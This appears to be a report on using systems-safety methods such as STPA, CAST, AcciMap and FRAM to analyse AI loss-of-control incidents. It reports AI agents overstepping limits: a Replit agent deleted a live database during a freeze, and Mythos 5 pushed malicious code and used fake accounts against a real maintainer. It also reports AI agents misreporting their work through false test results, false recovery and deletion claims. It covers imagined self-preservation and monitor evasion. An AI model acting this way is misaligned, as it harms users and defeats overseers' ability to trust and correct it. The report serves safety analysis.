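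According to the paper, there can be no evidence yet on whether the framework would work for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, no effective control structure would exist. The paper suggests that drawing one might still be useful because it could help designers see that they should not build the system. The paper does not compare STPA with other methods, and it tests the framework only on the hypothetical intelligence agency. An analyst can use its scenarios as prompts, but they are not evidence of how often these errors happen.

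### A stop command that comes too late

The three controllers in the STPA from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* are the AI company's safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. The engineer can also shut it down, and can give it instructions by chat or change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands.

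The researchers concentrate on hazard H-4, in which the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The whole system enters this state when supervisors underestimate a model. To prevent it, the company must keep its safeguards at least as strong as the model's abilities require. If the safeguards fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do.

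The safety team's late shutdown order is linked to several hazards, including H-4, and the researchers highlight two causes of the delay. The team may recognise the danger but lose time getting the shutdown approved, or a warning may be slow to reach them. The full list adds that a warning can get lost in routine data, and that automated systems may already have picked up harmful output when the command arrives. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged interaction about half an hour after it ends. That may be soon enough for an agent that only drafts code for later approval, but not for one that can act on live systems.

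A delay like this is dangerous even if the agent has no goal of its own. False feedback creates a different problem. The researchers connect misleading feedback with commands that are never given, not with late ones, because a late command means that a warning eventually got through, whereas a false report may mean that there is no warning at all. A company that only speeds up its approval procedure will make late commands rarer, but it won't help a safety team that sees no reason to stop the agent.

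It can also be hard to find out who has the authority to stop a model. The researchers examined companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and the relevant laws using STECA, a method that treats such documents as an early description of how a system is supposed to work. They found four control actions that the documents assign to nobody: maintaining the policy on what a model can access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, reporting safety incidents, and pausing or restricting a model's use. The documents name an executive who can approve temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but they name nobody who can restrict a model's use.

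The documents were more detailed about everyday safeguards, such as restrictions on which commands an agent can run, but the researchers still found four safeguards whose policies had no named owner. The companies may well have people in charge of all this and not say so in public.

An outside analyst should draw the missing controller as a box labelled "unknown" and not invent a plausible safety manager to fill it. The researchers labelled each element of their model as explicitly stated, implied or absent, and an analyst can label feedback lines the same way.

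The researchers also had an AI model generate about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and used a separate copy of the model to group them into broader types. They checked the scenarios themselves, but warn that AI assistance can skew which scenarios get considered. An analyst who works this way while investigating an AI component is relying on AI-written feedback in the analysis as well.

### The deleted database at Replit

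Replit runs a platform on which an AI agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin's posts during the episode, news reports and Replit's statements contain enough detail to sketch a control structure, but the sketch is only an illustration. A real investigation would need the agent's logs.

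Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. In messages that Lemkin shared, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier version, could not restore the database. According to an article from The Register, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which serves live users, and called this unacceptable.

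The accounts of a cover-up are less clear. SFist (2025) reported Lemkin's claim that the agent tried to hide the incident by fabricating reports and user data. But in the chronology in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained about fake data, fake reports and false test results before he reported the deletion. Those fabrications may have hidden bugs, as he said at the time, but they came too early to hide the deletion. An analyst should therefore treat them separately from the false claim about recovery. ABC7 News' *CEO of San Francisco tech company apologizes after AI chatbot goes rogue* (2025) reported that Masad promised a postmortem to determine what had happened, so Replit did not regard the matter as settled either.

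For this case, the box labelled "AI" should contain the model and the tools it used to change code and data. Replit's system for saving earlier versions belongs outside the box, because the analyst needs to compare that system's records with the agent's statements.

The agent was both a controller and a controlled process. Lemkin instructed it through chat, and it controlled the application's code and database. Replit was above them both, since it decided what the agent could access and which documents it could consult. Lemkin could also use the rollback function himself, a control action that did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

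The freeze appears in the diagram as an arrow from Lemkin to the agent. It was an instruction, and he wrote that there was no way to enforce it on platforms like Replit. He reported that the agent broke a freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he posted this complaint. The freeze therefore depended on the agent obeying it. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, Replit's applications had used one database for both testing and live customer data. The agent could therefore reach the live data during ordinary development work.

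The agent's process model is harder to fill in. The agent had Lemkin's instructions, including the freeze. It later wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this explanation is also feedback from the agent, so the analyst should record it as the agent's account. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which suggests it lacked accurate information about recovery. Public accounts include little about what the agent knew of Lemkin's habits or of how he checked its work. Its assigned goal was to build the application, and the analyst leaves the line for a possible goal of its own blank for now.

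The feedback lines to Lemkin are easier to label.

| Feedback | Who produces it | Could the agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages about its actions and the chances of recovery | The agent | Yes, it wrote them |
| Test results in the chat | A test program, with the agent reporting the results | Yes, and Lemkin said that it misreported them |
| Records in the application | The database | Yes, it could write to the database, and Lemkin said that it had also created 4,000 records of fictional people |
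| Documentation about rollback | Replit's staff | Public accounts give no sign that it could |
| Saved versions of the project | Replit's platform | Unknown |
| The restored data after a rollback | Replit's platform and the database | Unknown, but it did not prevent the recovery |

The first three rows are what a user sees during ordinary work, and the agent could affect all of them. Better information about rollbacks was available. Neon, which supplies the technology for Replit's version history, had described a feature for restoring earlier versions of both code and data. The Stack quoted documentation stating that a rollback included "any database changes", but the same passage described the rollback as affecting the user's "development environment", so a user might still have wondered whether it covered live data.

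Lemkin's reliance on the agent is understandable, because people use a product like this by asking the agent to do things, and asking it about recovery was the natural next step. A CAST investigator would want to know why the product did not show him the state of his saved versions as soon as the database disappeared. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent. Challenging it would help only if he could check the answer somewhere else.

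### The false report as an error and as concealment

If the agent was simply mistaken, its process model contained the false belief that rollback could not restore the database, and it passed that belief on to Lemkin. SFist reported that Replit explained the claim this way, as a "hallucination", the usual term for an AI model's confident false statements. The agent may instead have had no stored information about rollback and composed an answer that sounded right, which is how the analyst Torsten Volk described the general problem to TechTarget. In either case, the diagram is missing an arrow from Replit's documentation to the agent.

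Now suppose the agent concealed the truth. The same chat message reaches Lemkin and gives him the same false belief, but the analyst has to fill in the agent's box differently.

| Entry in the diagram | If the report was an error | If the report was concealment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's information about rollback | Wrong or missing | Good enough to know that recovery was possible |
| The agent's model of Lemkin | Plays no part | Lemkin may give up on recovery if the agent says it is impossible |
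| The agent's possible goal | Not needed | An outcome that the false report served |
| Lemkin's belief | Recovery is impossible | Recovery is impossible |
| Lemkin's likely unsafe control action | He does not order a rollback | He does not order a rollback |

Public accounts do not contain enough information to fill in the entries that concealment requires. The possible goal is especially hard to fill in, because the agent had already admitted deleting the database, and saying that the loss was permanent made what it had done look worse. Perhaps the claim would have discouraged further questions or protected the agent's later changes from a rollback, but there is no evidence for either. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options.

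The earlier false test results are more plausibly concealment, because they could have had an obvious purpose, to make unfinished work look finished. But they came through a different feedback channel and concerned different facts. Even if an investigator showed that the agent had deliberately misreported the tests, the claim about rollback could still have been a mistake. In both cases, the investigator would look for the missing entries in the agent's records.

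The last two rows of the table are the same for both explanations, so a company can deal with much of the problem before it knows which is true. Within days, Replit announced that it had begun automatically separating development and production databases, which removes the agent's direct control over live data during development. It had also improved the rollback system and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes would help whether the agent had been mistaken or deceptive.

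Masad also said that Replit was fixing the agent's lack of access to the right documentation. This would help if the agent didn't know about rollback, but not if it knew and misreported it, so this is the only fix whose value depends on why the agent was wrong. Users would be safer if the platform itself displayed the saved versions and let them restore one without going through the agent.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production database. An analyst who drew the July structure would now need to delete the arrow from the agent to the production database and check whether the change had created any new routes. Keeping the diagram up to date is useful because a later CAST can start from it, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out. If the feedback lines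 also have their labels, investigators will know from the first day which reports the agent could have written or changed, and can secure the others before anyone deletes them.

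## Placing an AI component in an AcciMap or a FRAM model

An AcciMap arranges decisions, actions and conditions on levels that run from government down to equipment. An analyst can add an AI agent's contributions without deciding whether the agent is a controller or a controlled process, but choosing their level is difficult. FRAM has no levels, so it avoids this difficulty. However, its explanation of why work goes wrong does not fit an agent that may be pursuing a goal of its own.

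### Equipment or actor

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) illustrates AcciMap with a lorry that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The map shows a narrow road and a roadside boulder simply as conditions. It shows the driver's planning, the transport schedule and road maintenance as decisions, each with a yes-or-no question beside it about whether it was good enough. A second version of the map adds panels for recording the goals, priorities and criteria of good performance of the regional planner and the transport scheduler.

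An analyst who puts an AI component on the bottom level, "equipment and surroundings", gives it no such panel. This works well for the hospital algorithm in Incident 124, because engineers and administrators higher on the map made the decisions that need explaining. It works badly for the coding agent that edited its tests. "Agent altered the test file" would be a condition, like ice on a road, and the analyst would have no reason to ask what information the agent had or how else it could have passed the tests. The analysis would point to locking the file as the obvious remedy, even though the agent got around the lock.

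If the agent is among the actors, the analyst asks what it was supposed to achieve, what it may have been pursuing instead, and which options it had, as Rasmussen did for the scheduler. AcciMap therefore has a place for a motive, which Leveson's STAMP diagrams of Walkerton lacked. But investigators usually explain a person's decision by the workplace, including the schedule, the instructions and the supervision. A model's tendencies come largely from training, which happened earlier and often at another company, so an analyst who looks only at working conditions will leave the developer off the map. Readers may also assume that the agent was trying to do its job, as they would with a lorry driver.

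The analyst can avoid most of these problems because an AcciMap arranges contributions rather than components, so one agent can appear in several places. The agent's actions can go on the level of activities, next to any goal it may have had and the evidence for that goal. Its tools, permissions and files go below, with the equipment. The choice of training objective and the decision to give the agent access both belong on the company level, the first under the developer's name and the second under the name of the company that used the agent. The arrow from the training to the agent's action should be dotted until there is evidence that the training contributed.

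An AcciMap of the Replit deletion would show the agent's destruction of the database and its false statement about recovery on the activity level, next to Lemkin's instruction to freeze all changes. The equipment level would hold the database used for both testing and live data, and the saved versions that made recovery possible. Replit's level would hold the agent's access to live data and its lack of proper documentation. Whoever trained the underlying model would need a box on the same level, marked "unknown" until an investigator establishes whether the training played a part. The levels for regulators and government would stay empty until someone checks whether any rule applied.

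### When the component writes the managers' reports

In Rasmussen's hierarchy, laws, policies and plans pass downwards, while work reports, operations reviews and incident reports pass upwards. An AI agent may work mainly at the bottom level and still write many of the reports that pass upwards. For example, an agent affects decisions on three levels if it maintains a company's software, drafts the weekly review that managers read, and prepares the incident summaries that the company sends to a regulator.

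The analyst could draw one box at the bottom of the map with long arrows to the managers and the regulator. This would make the common source easy to see but show little about how each of them used the information. Alternatively, the analyst could draw a separate box on every level, such as "review omitted the failed tests" beside the managers and "summary omitted the failed tests" beside the regulator. This explains each decision better, but a reader could mistake the boxes for independent failures.

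Separate boxes with a shared colour or symbol are probably the best compromise. The analyst can then cover every marked box and see what information about the hazard would still have reached each level. This matters because, as Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the regulator uses a copy of the same model to summarise the reports it receives, that summary needs the mark as well.

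### Is a training objective a local pressure?

The drift that Rasmussen describes begins with people's freedom to choose how they meet the targets of their job. They try different methods, and Rasmussen compares this variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They discover which methods take less effort, and managers make clear which ones cost less. The pressures to save effort and money push work away from the boundaries of exhaustion and bankruptcy and towards a third boundary, the limit of safe operation.

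People often cannot see that limit, because the danger of breaching one defence depends on what other people have done to the rest. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for its design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew's work each tried to be cost-effective in their own area, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

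Training an AI model resembles the process Rasmussen describes. It tries out variations in behaviour and strengthens those that score well, regardless of how they achieve the score. If a developer rewards a coding agent whenever the tests pass, training will favour any easy way of passing them, which can include editing the tests. Rasmussen's account therefore explains well how a possible goal could arise without anybody intending it.

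A training objective explains what an AI agent does at work less well than timetable pressure explains what a ferry captain does. The captain is under pressure on the day of the voyage, and the company can reduce it by relaxing the timetable. A training objective has already had its effect by the time a company uses the model, and the resulting tendency remains even if nobody at that company cares about test scores. The analyst should therefore record the training objective as an earlier cause at the developer's level. Current pressures, such as a time limit or an instruction to finish at all costs, need their own boxes because the company can change them without retraining the model.

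People's behaviour drifts gradually, so an investigator looks for a decline over years. A deployed model usually stays the same until the developer updates it, and then its behaviour can change overnight. It may also change between updates if the model keeps a memory or reads its own earlier work, but release dates are a sensible place to start looking.

Another difference is that people have their own reasons to stay away from the limit. Rasmussen lists the risk of failure among the things that guide their choices, and a ship's captain, for example, is on board and could be hurt in an accident. An AI agent is only as cautious as its training and instructions make it. But Rasmussen's account applies unchanged to the developer's staff, who choose training objectives under ordinary pressure to save money and release a product before their competitors. An AcciMap should include that pressure.

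Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near them. With an AI agent, it makes sense for a company to disclose which actions are dangerous, but not the exact activity level that triggers a monitor's alarm. Knowing that level would help an honest agent very little, and would let an agent that adjusts to its controls stay just below it.

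### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods, including AcciMap, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They relied on a preliminary official report and news coverage because the NTSB's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), had not yet come out.

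Their AcciMap has eight levels, with national committees and international influences above the usual six. They began with an Actor Map, a companion diagram that places people and organisations on the levels, and found 19 actors who could have influenced events. The AcciMap shows 39 decisions, actions and events. Stanton and Salmon (2020) explain in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that the purpose is to move attention from the driver and the pedestrian to the wider influences that were necessary for the collision.

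The driving software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle. It then called for emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had disabled the braking system built into the car, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Stanton and colleagues explain the human decisions. The engineers had disabled the brakes because false alarms could make the ride erratic. The driver worked eight-hour shifts alone, had to watch a screen as well as the road, and had probably become complacent about the automation. They give no such explanation for why the software was slow to recognize the pedestrian. None of their 21 recommendations is for Uber to find out why the software misclassified her, although the recommended new standards for vehicle automation and fuller analysis of technical risks might lead someone to investigate this.

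In practice, the study analysed the software as equipment. This was reasonable for an early study of a system that showed no sign of having its own goal, and the disabled brakes were an important finding. But an analyst who treated an AI agent the same way would not explain the behaviour that most needs explaining.

They judged AcciMap the best of the eight methods for road collisions, partly on their own ratings of how practical each one was. AcciMap fell short on only one of Rasmussen's principles, because its static diagram cannot show how work migrates from safe to unsafe over time. They suggest adding causal loop diagrams, which show how one change feeds back into another. An analyst studying an AI agent could at least write dates on the boxes, so readers can see whether a model update came before or after the safeguards weakened. *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* (Read,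 O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples in its comparison of automation-related accidents from different kinds of transport.

### A coding agent in six functions

In FRAM the analyst models activities, and whoever performs an activity is a secondary detail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the work around an AI company's coding agent as six functions:

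1. A developer uses the agent to develop software.
2. The agent writes and executes code changes.
3. Automated checks and reviewers decide whether the changes enter the company's shared code.
4. A monitoring system and human reviewers oversee the agent's activity.
5. The platform team provides computing infrastructure.
6. The safety team, company leaders and others set policies and permissions.

The first four vary from task to task. The researchers assume the last two are stable during any task, though they can change over weeks or months.

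The third function should stop a bad change. The decision there draws on the developer's approval, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. However, the monitor examines a session only after it ends, so its score may arrive when the code is already in use.

The researchers then asked what would happen if several functions were at the looser end of their acceptable range at the same time. They found four ways in which the safeguards could gradually lose their value, or in one case lose it suddenly, without any single control failing:

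- **Drift.** The safeguards weaken together under the same pressure to work faster.
- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent, but its monitoring still suits the previous model.
- **Saturation.** The agent reads the company's code before each task and adds to it afterwards. Over months, its own habits and biases enter the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what is normal.
- **Anchoring.** The reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this.

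To get these results, the researchers had to drop, for the AI agent, FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little. Under that assumption, most of the variation in a model comes from people and organisations. This is reasonable for a pump or a thermostat, but an AI agent can respond to similar requests in quite different ways. The researchers suggested that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense.

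The four patterns are plausible, but the researchers have not shown that they occur. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but public documents describe only how work is supposed to happen. It is reassuring that the researchers rejected one pattern, in which data leaked out through side effects of the agent's work, because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

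### Variation and deliberate adaptation

Even after that change, FRAM has a more serious limit because it still assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best. The researchers point out that an agent changing its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

The anchoring pattern shows that allowing the agent to vary more does not remove the limit. Suppose the quality of the agent's explanations varies at random. Sometimes a persuasive explanation will accompany a bad change, and the reviewer will approve it. FRAM handles this well, because the loss comes from two ordinary variations that happened to coincide. An agent that adapts could write its most persuasive explanations for its bad changes. The combination would then no longer be a coincidence, but the functions and the links between them would look the same in both cases.

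FRAM's usual remedy is to damp unwanted variation, which also needs care. If reviewers differ widely in how thoroughly they check code, more consistent reviews will catch more honest mistakes, but which changes they check should stay unpredictable.

An analyst can still start with FRAM on its usual assumptions and then check whether the agent could recognise and use each pattern. For example, saturation is more worrying if the agent can write a weak test today that will be used on its own code next month. It helps to add a link for anything the agent can find out about its controls. In the six-function model, the company's policies already reach the agent as instructions and restrictions. If the agent can also read the alert thresholds, the analyst should draw that as a separate link.

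The researchers recommend doing STPA before FRAM, though they accept that a full analysis may move between the two. Finding a pattern that the agent could exploit is a good reason to return to STPA, because an STPA loss scenario can represent a deliberate act and a FRAM function cannot.

### Breaking links in an imagined traffic system

Other researchers have removed pieces from a model of a system to try to forecast what an AI with goals might do. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with a broad range of human-like abilities, managing the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They called it MILTON and gave it four goals: safety, efficiency, care for the environment and economic performance.

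The EAST method describes a system as three networks: one of tasks, one of the people, organisations and machines that perform them, and one of the information they need. MILTON's system had five main tasks, 33 actors and 41 pieces of information. In the "broken links" version of EAST, the analyst takes each connection between two tasks or two actors, supposes that a piece of information does not get across, and writes down what could go wrong. For example, if crash data does not reach MILTON, it cannot learn which conditions are causing crashes.

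This produced 363 risks, of which 141 came from links between tasks and 222 from links between MILTON and other actors. A risk could belong to several categories.

| Category | Links between tasks | Links between actors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Design | – | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| MILTON removes itself from human control | 11 | 10 |
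| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 |

The figures count entries in a list and are not estimates of probability. The three self-preservation risks could matter more than all the efficiency risks together. One analyst broke the links and colleagues reviewed the results, but nobody outside the team checked them.

The risks to human control mostly involve MILTON failing to report its plans, behaviour or reasons to its controllers, "intentionally or unintentionally". For example, it might leave out rising crash figures and so avoid losing some of its functions or autonomy. This comes close to concealment, but the method represents it with the same broken link as a fault in the data connection.

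In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) carried out a similar exercise for an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. As well as breaking links, they broke nodes in a Work Domain Analysis, which maps a system's purposes and values to its functions and physical parts. They sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing the ability to manage without AI).

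In *Summoning the demon?*, Read and Salmon conclude that existing defence design procedures could manage most of the performance risks of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that goal alignment and superintelligence are new to conventional safety management. They describe the most critical risks as those in which the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or becomes too intelligent for people to manage. They propose controls on developers, within the AGI and in wider society.

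### Goals and their effects

Both studies show that ordinary systems methods can lead analysts to risks they might not have looked for, such as self-preservation. But the studies only partly represent the goals behind those risks. MILTON's assigned goals are in the model, and its "objective functions" are among the most connected pieces of information, but "self-preservation" is a label the researchers gave to three of the results. The networks contain nothing that would make MILTON withhold one piece of information and pass on another.

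The aircraft study probably comes closer, because a Work Domain Analysis includes purposes and values, so an analyst can ask what happens when one of them fails. This analysis can show what the system would lose, but not how the AGI would respond if its operators blocked its first attempt.

The broken-links procedure also tests one link at a time and considers only information that fails to arrive. A component with a goal would have reason to interfere with several links at once and leave the rest alone. If MILTON tended to preserve its own authority, it might withhold crash figures and its future plans but keep sending accurate traffic reports, so that its controllers saw nothing unusual. It might also send false crash figures, which the procedure would miss because the information still arrives.

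An analyst can adapt the procedure to cover this by allowing each link to be false, as well as intact or broken, and by starting from a possible goal. The analyst then lists the links that the component would have to break or falsify to reach that goal, and checks whether it has the access to do so. For MILTON, the analyst would check whether the controllers also receive crash figures from the police or hospitals. If they do, MILTON would have to falsify those too, or its figures would soon stop matching them.

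## Finding out why the AI component acted as it did

In the third step of CAST, the investigator asks why each component behaved as it did. The tower controller's behaviour at Lexington was explained by circumstances that any tired person would recognise. With an AI component, several very different explanations can fit the same log. They require different fixes, so the investigator needs ways to test them against each other.

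### Five explanations for one false report

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat, files and a command line, and had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks, sometimes in good faith and sometimes to cause trouble. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. One agent agreed to keep an outsider's secret, and the outsider then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting the email. It reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox at the provider.

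An investigator could explain that report in at least five ways:

1. The agent lacked the ability. It did not understand that resetting its mail program would leave the provider's copy in place.
2. The instructions were unclear. The agent took "delete" to mean that it should no longer be able to reach the email itself.
3. Training had rewarded a habit. Reports of success had scored well, whether or not they were true, so the agent produced one.
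4. The agent believed that the situation was a test. If the secret and the outsider were fictional, a loose end in the mailbox would not matter.
5. The agent had a goal of its own and concealed the truth to serve it. It might have known that the email was still there and wanted the outsider to stop asking.

The published facts favour the first explanation, since the agent did lack the tool, but they don't exclude the others. To exclude them, somebody would have to rerun the episode with something changed.

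### What each explanation predicts

An investigator who has a stored copy of the model can rerun it on a version of the incident that states the limits more plainly, makes the harm more obviously real, or changes how likely it seems that anyone will check.

| Explanation | If the instructions state the limit plainly | If the harm is plainly real and serious | If nobody seems likely to check |
|---|---|---|---|
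| Lack of ability | The act continues, and so do similar failures on harmless tasks | No change | No change |
| Unclear instructions | The act stops | The act may stop, if the stakes show what the instructions meant | No change |
| A habit rewarded in training | The act becomes rarer but may return during long work | Little change | Little change, unless graders punished the habit when they saw it |
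| Belief that the situation was a test | The act may continue, if the model treats the limit as part of the fiction | The act stops once the model accepts that the harm is real | Little change |
| A goal of its own, with concealment | The component looks for another route | The act continues as long as it serves the outcome | The act becomes more common, and reports become less truthful |

These are tendencies, and two explanations can both be true. For example, a habit of finishing the task whatever the consequences could produce a convenient belief that the task is only a test.

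A model that believes its targets are fictional may do things it would otherwise refuse, while one that suspects researchers are examining its conduct may behave better than usual. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, calls the suspicion that the surroundings are fake "simulation awareness" and the suspicion that somebody is testing the model "evaluation awareness". Any replay can trigger either suspicion. A component with a concealed goal could also recognise the replay and behave well, so bad behaviour in a replay is more informative to the investigator than good behaviour.

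### The incident of July 2026

AISI's own testing produced the most thoroughly investigated case so far. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it put seven models through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

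The test conditions were unusually permissive. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. Mythos 5 therefore did not break out of anything to reach the outside world.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried permitted methods and, when those failed, chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the code an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried again.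 It continued until it had used up its allowance of text. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

CAST also covers why the people acted as they did, and here the answers are fairly clear. Because of a configuration error, the instructions for some exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions. AISI told Cyber Daily that exercises with no apparent solution had pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In STAMP's terms, the evaluators' process model of Mythos 5 was wrong.

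Anthropic had also misjudged how its models would behave. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's experiments on this incident help to interpret the separate AISI case.

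### Replaying the decision

The log of a run is the best evidence of what a component did and in what order, but we can't tell from it which of the five explanations applies, because a confused model and a deceptive one could have submitted the same code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore went back to the moment before the submission and changed what the model knew.

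They could do this because, when the text of a run grows too long for the model to handle, the model condenses it into a summary and carries on from there. The researchers generated such a summary at the chosen moment and replaced words that misdescribed real people as simulated, such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not among the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator with no internet connection supplied realistic responses to the model's commands for up to 50 turns. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

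Mythos 5 continued the attack at every level, including in every replay with all 16 clarifications, even though the clarifications changed what it said about the attack. The researchers also interrupted it at the same point and asked about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

They next added a section headed with an order not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. AISI rightly finds this concerning, but an investigator should pay as much attention to the other 22, because a plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks that 16 pieces of information had failed to stop.

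The replays also fit the "unclear instructions" explanation slightly better than they first appear to. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would normally put limits on scope in the instructions, not in a summary of earlier work. The edited summaries still listed parts of the attack among the next steps, so they contradicted themselves, and Mythos 5 commented on the contradiction in its reasoning.

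Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made the model less likely to attack, but it almost never stopped an attack it had begun.

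A replay inherits everything before its starting point, so a model may go on behaving badly simply because its notes describe a project already under way. The model may also recognize that the replay is simulated, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. In their broader tests, it stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. This problem is much smaller for Mythos 5, the model that matters here, which considered that possibility in only 9% of the replays of the incident. Another concern is that all the results were classified by Opus 5, another Anthropic model and one of those that attacked in the replays.

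### What written reasoning is worth

Models like Mythos 5 write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought. In the AISI incident, this text supports conflicting accounts of the model's motive. iTnews quotes a passage in which the model judged it more likely that GitHub, the public site that hosts the software project, was "genuinely real". The model then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

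Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it mentions what caused the answer, and they can measure this by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

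The package incident provides a newer measurement that is closer to what an investigator needs. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, after editing the record to include signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the belief in the written reasoning had been driving the action, the model should have gone ahead in far fewer replays.

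In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked it back.

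Automated monitoring carries the same danger. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the package incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. In the control structure, a chain of thought is therefore labelled "written by the component".

Sometimes the component did not write the reasoning in the record, because developers often supply another model's summary in place of the original text. When AISI replayed the incident with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. The record of the original incident also contained such a refusal. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model added these refusals itself. An investigator who mistook one for Mythos 5's own words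 might reach the serious conclusion that Mythos 5 had recognised the attack as wrong and continued anyway.

Omissions from a model's written reasoning are also hard to interpret. In the replays, models explicitly considered the harm they might do in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. It is impossible to tell from the text whether the models gave no thought to harm in the remaining runs or gave it some weight without writing it down.

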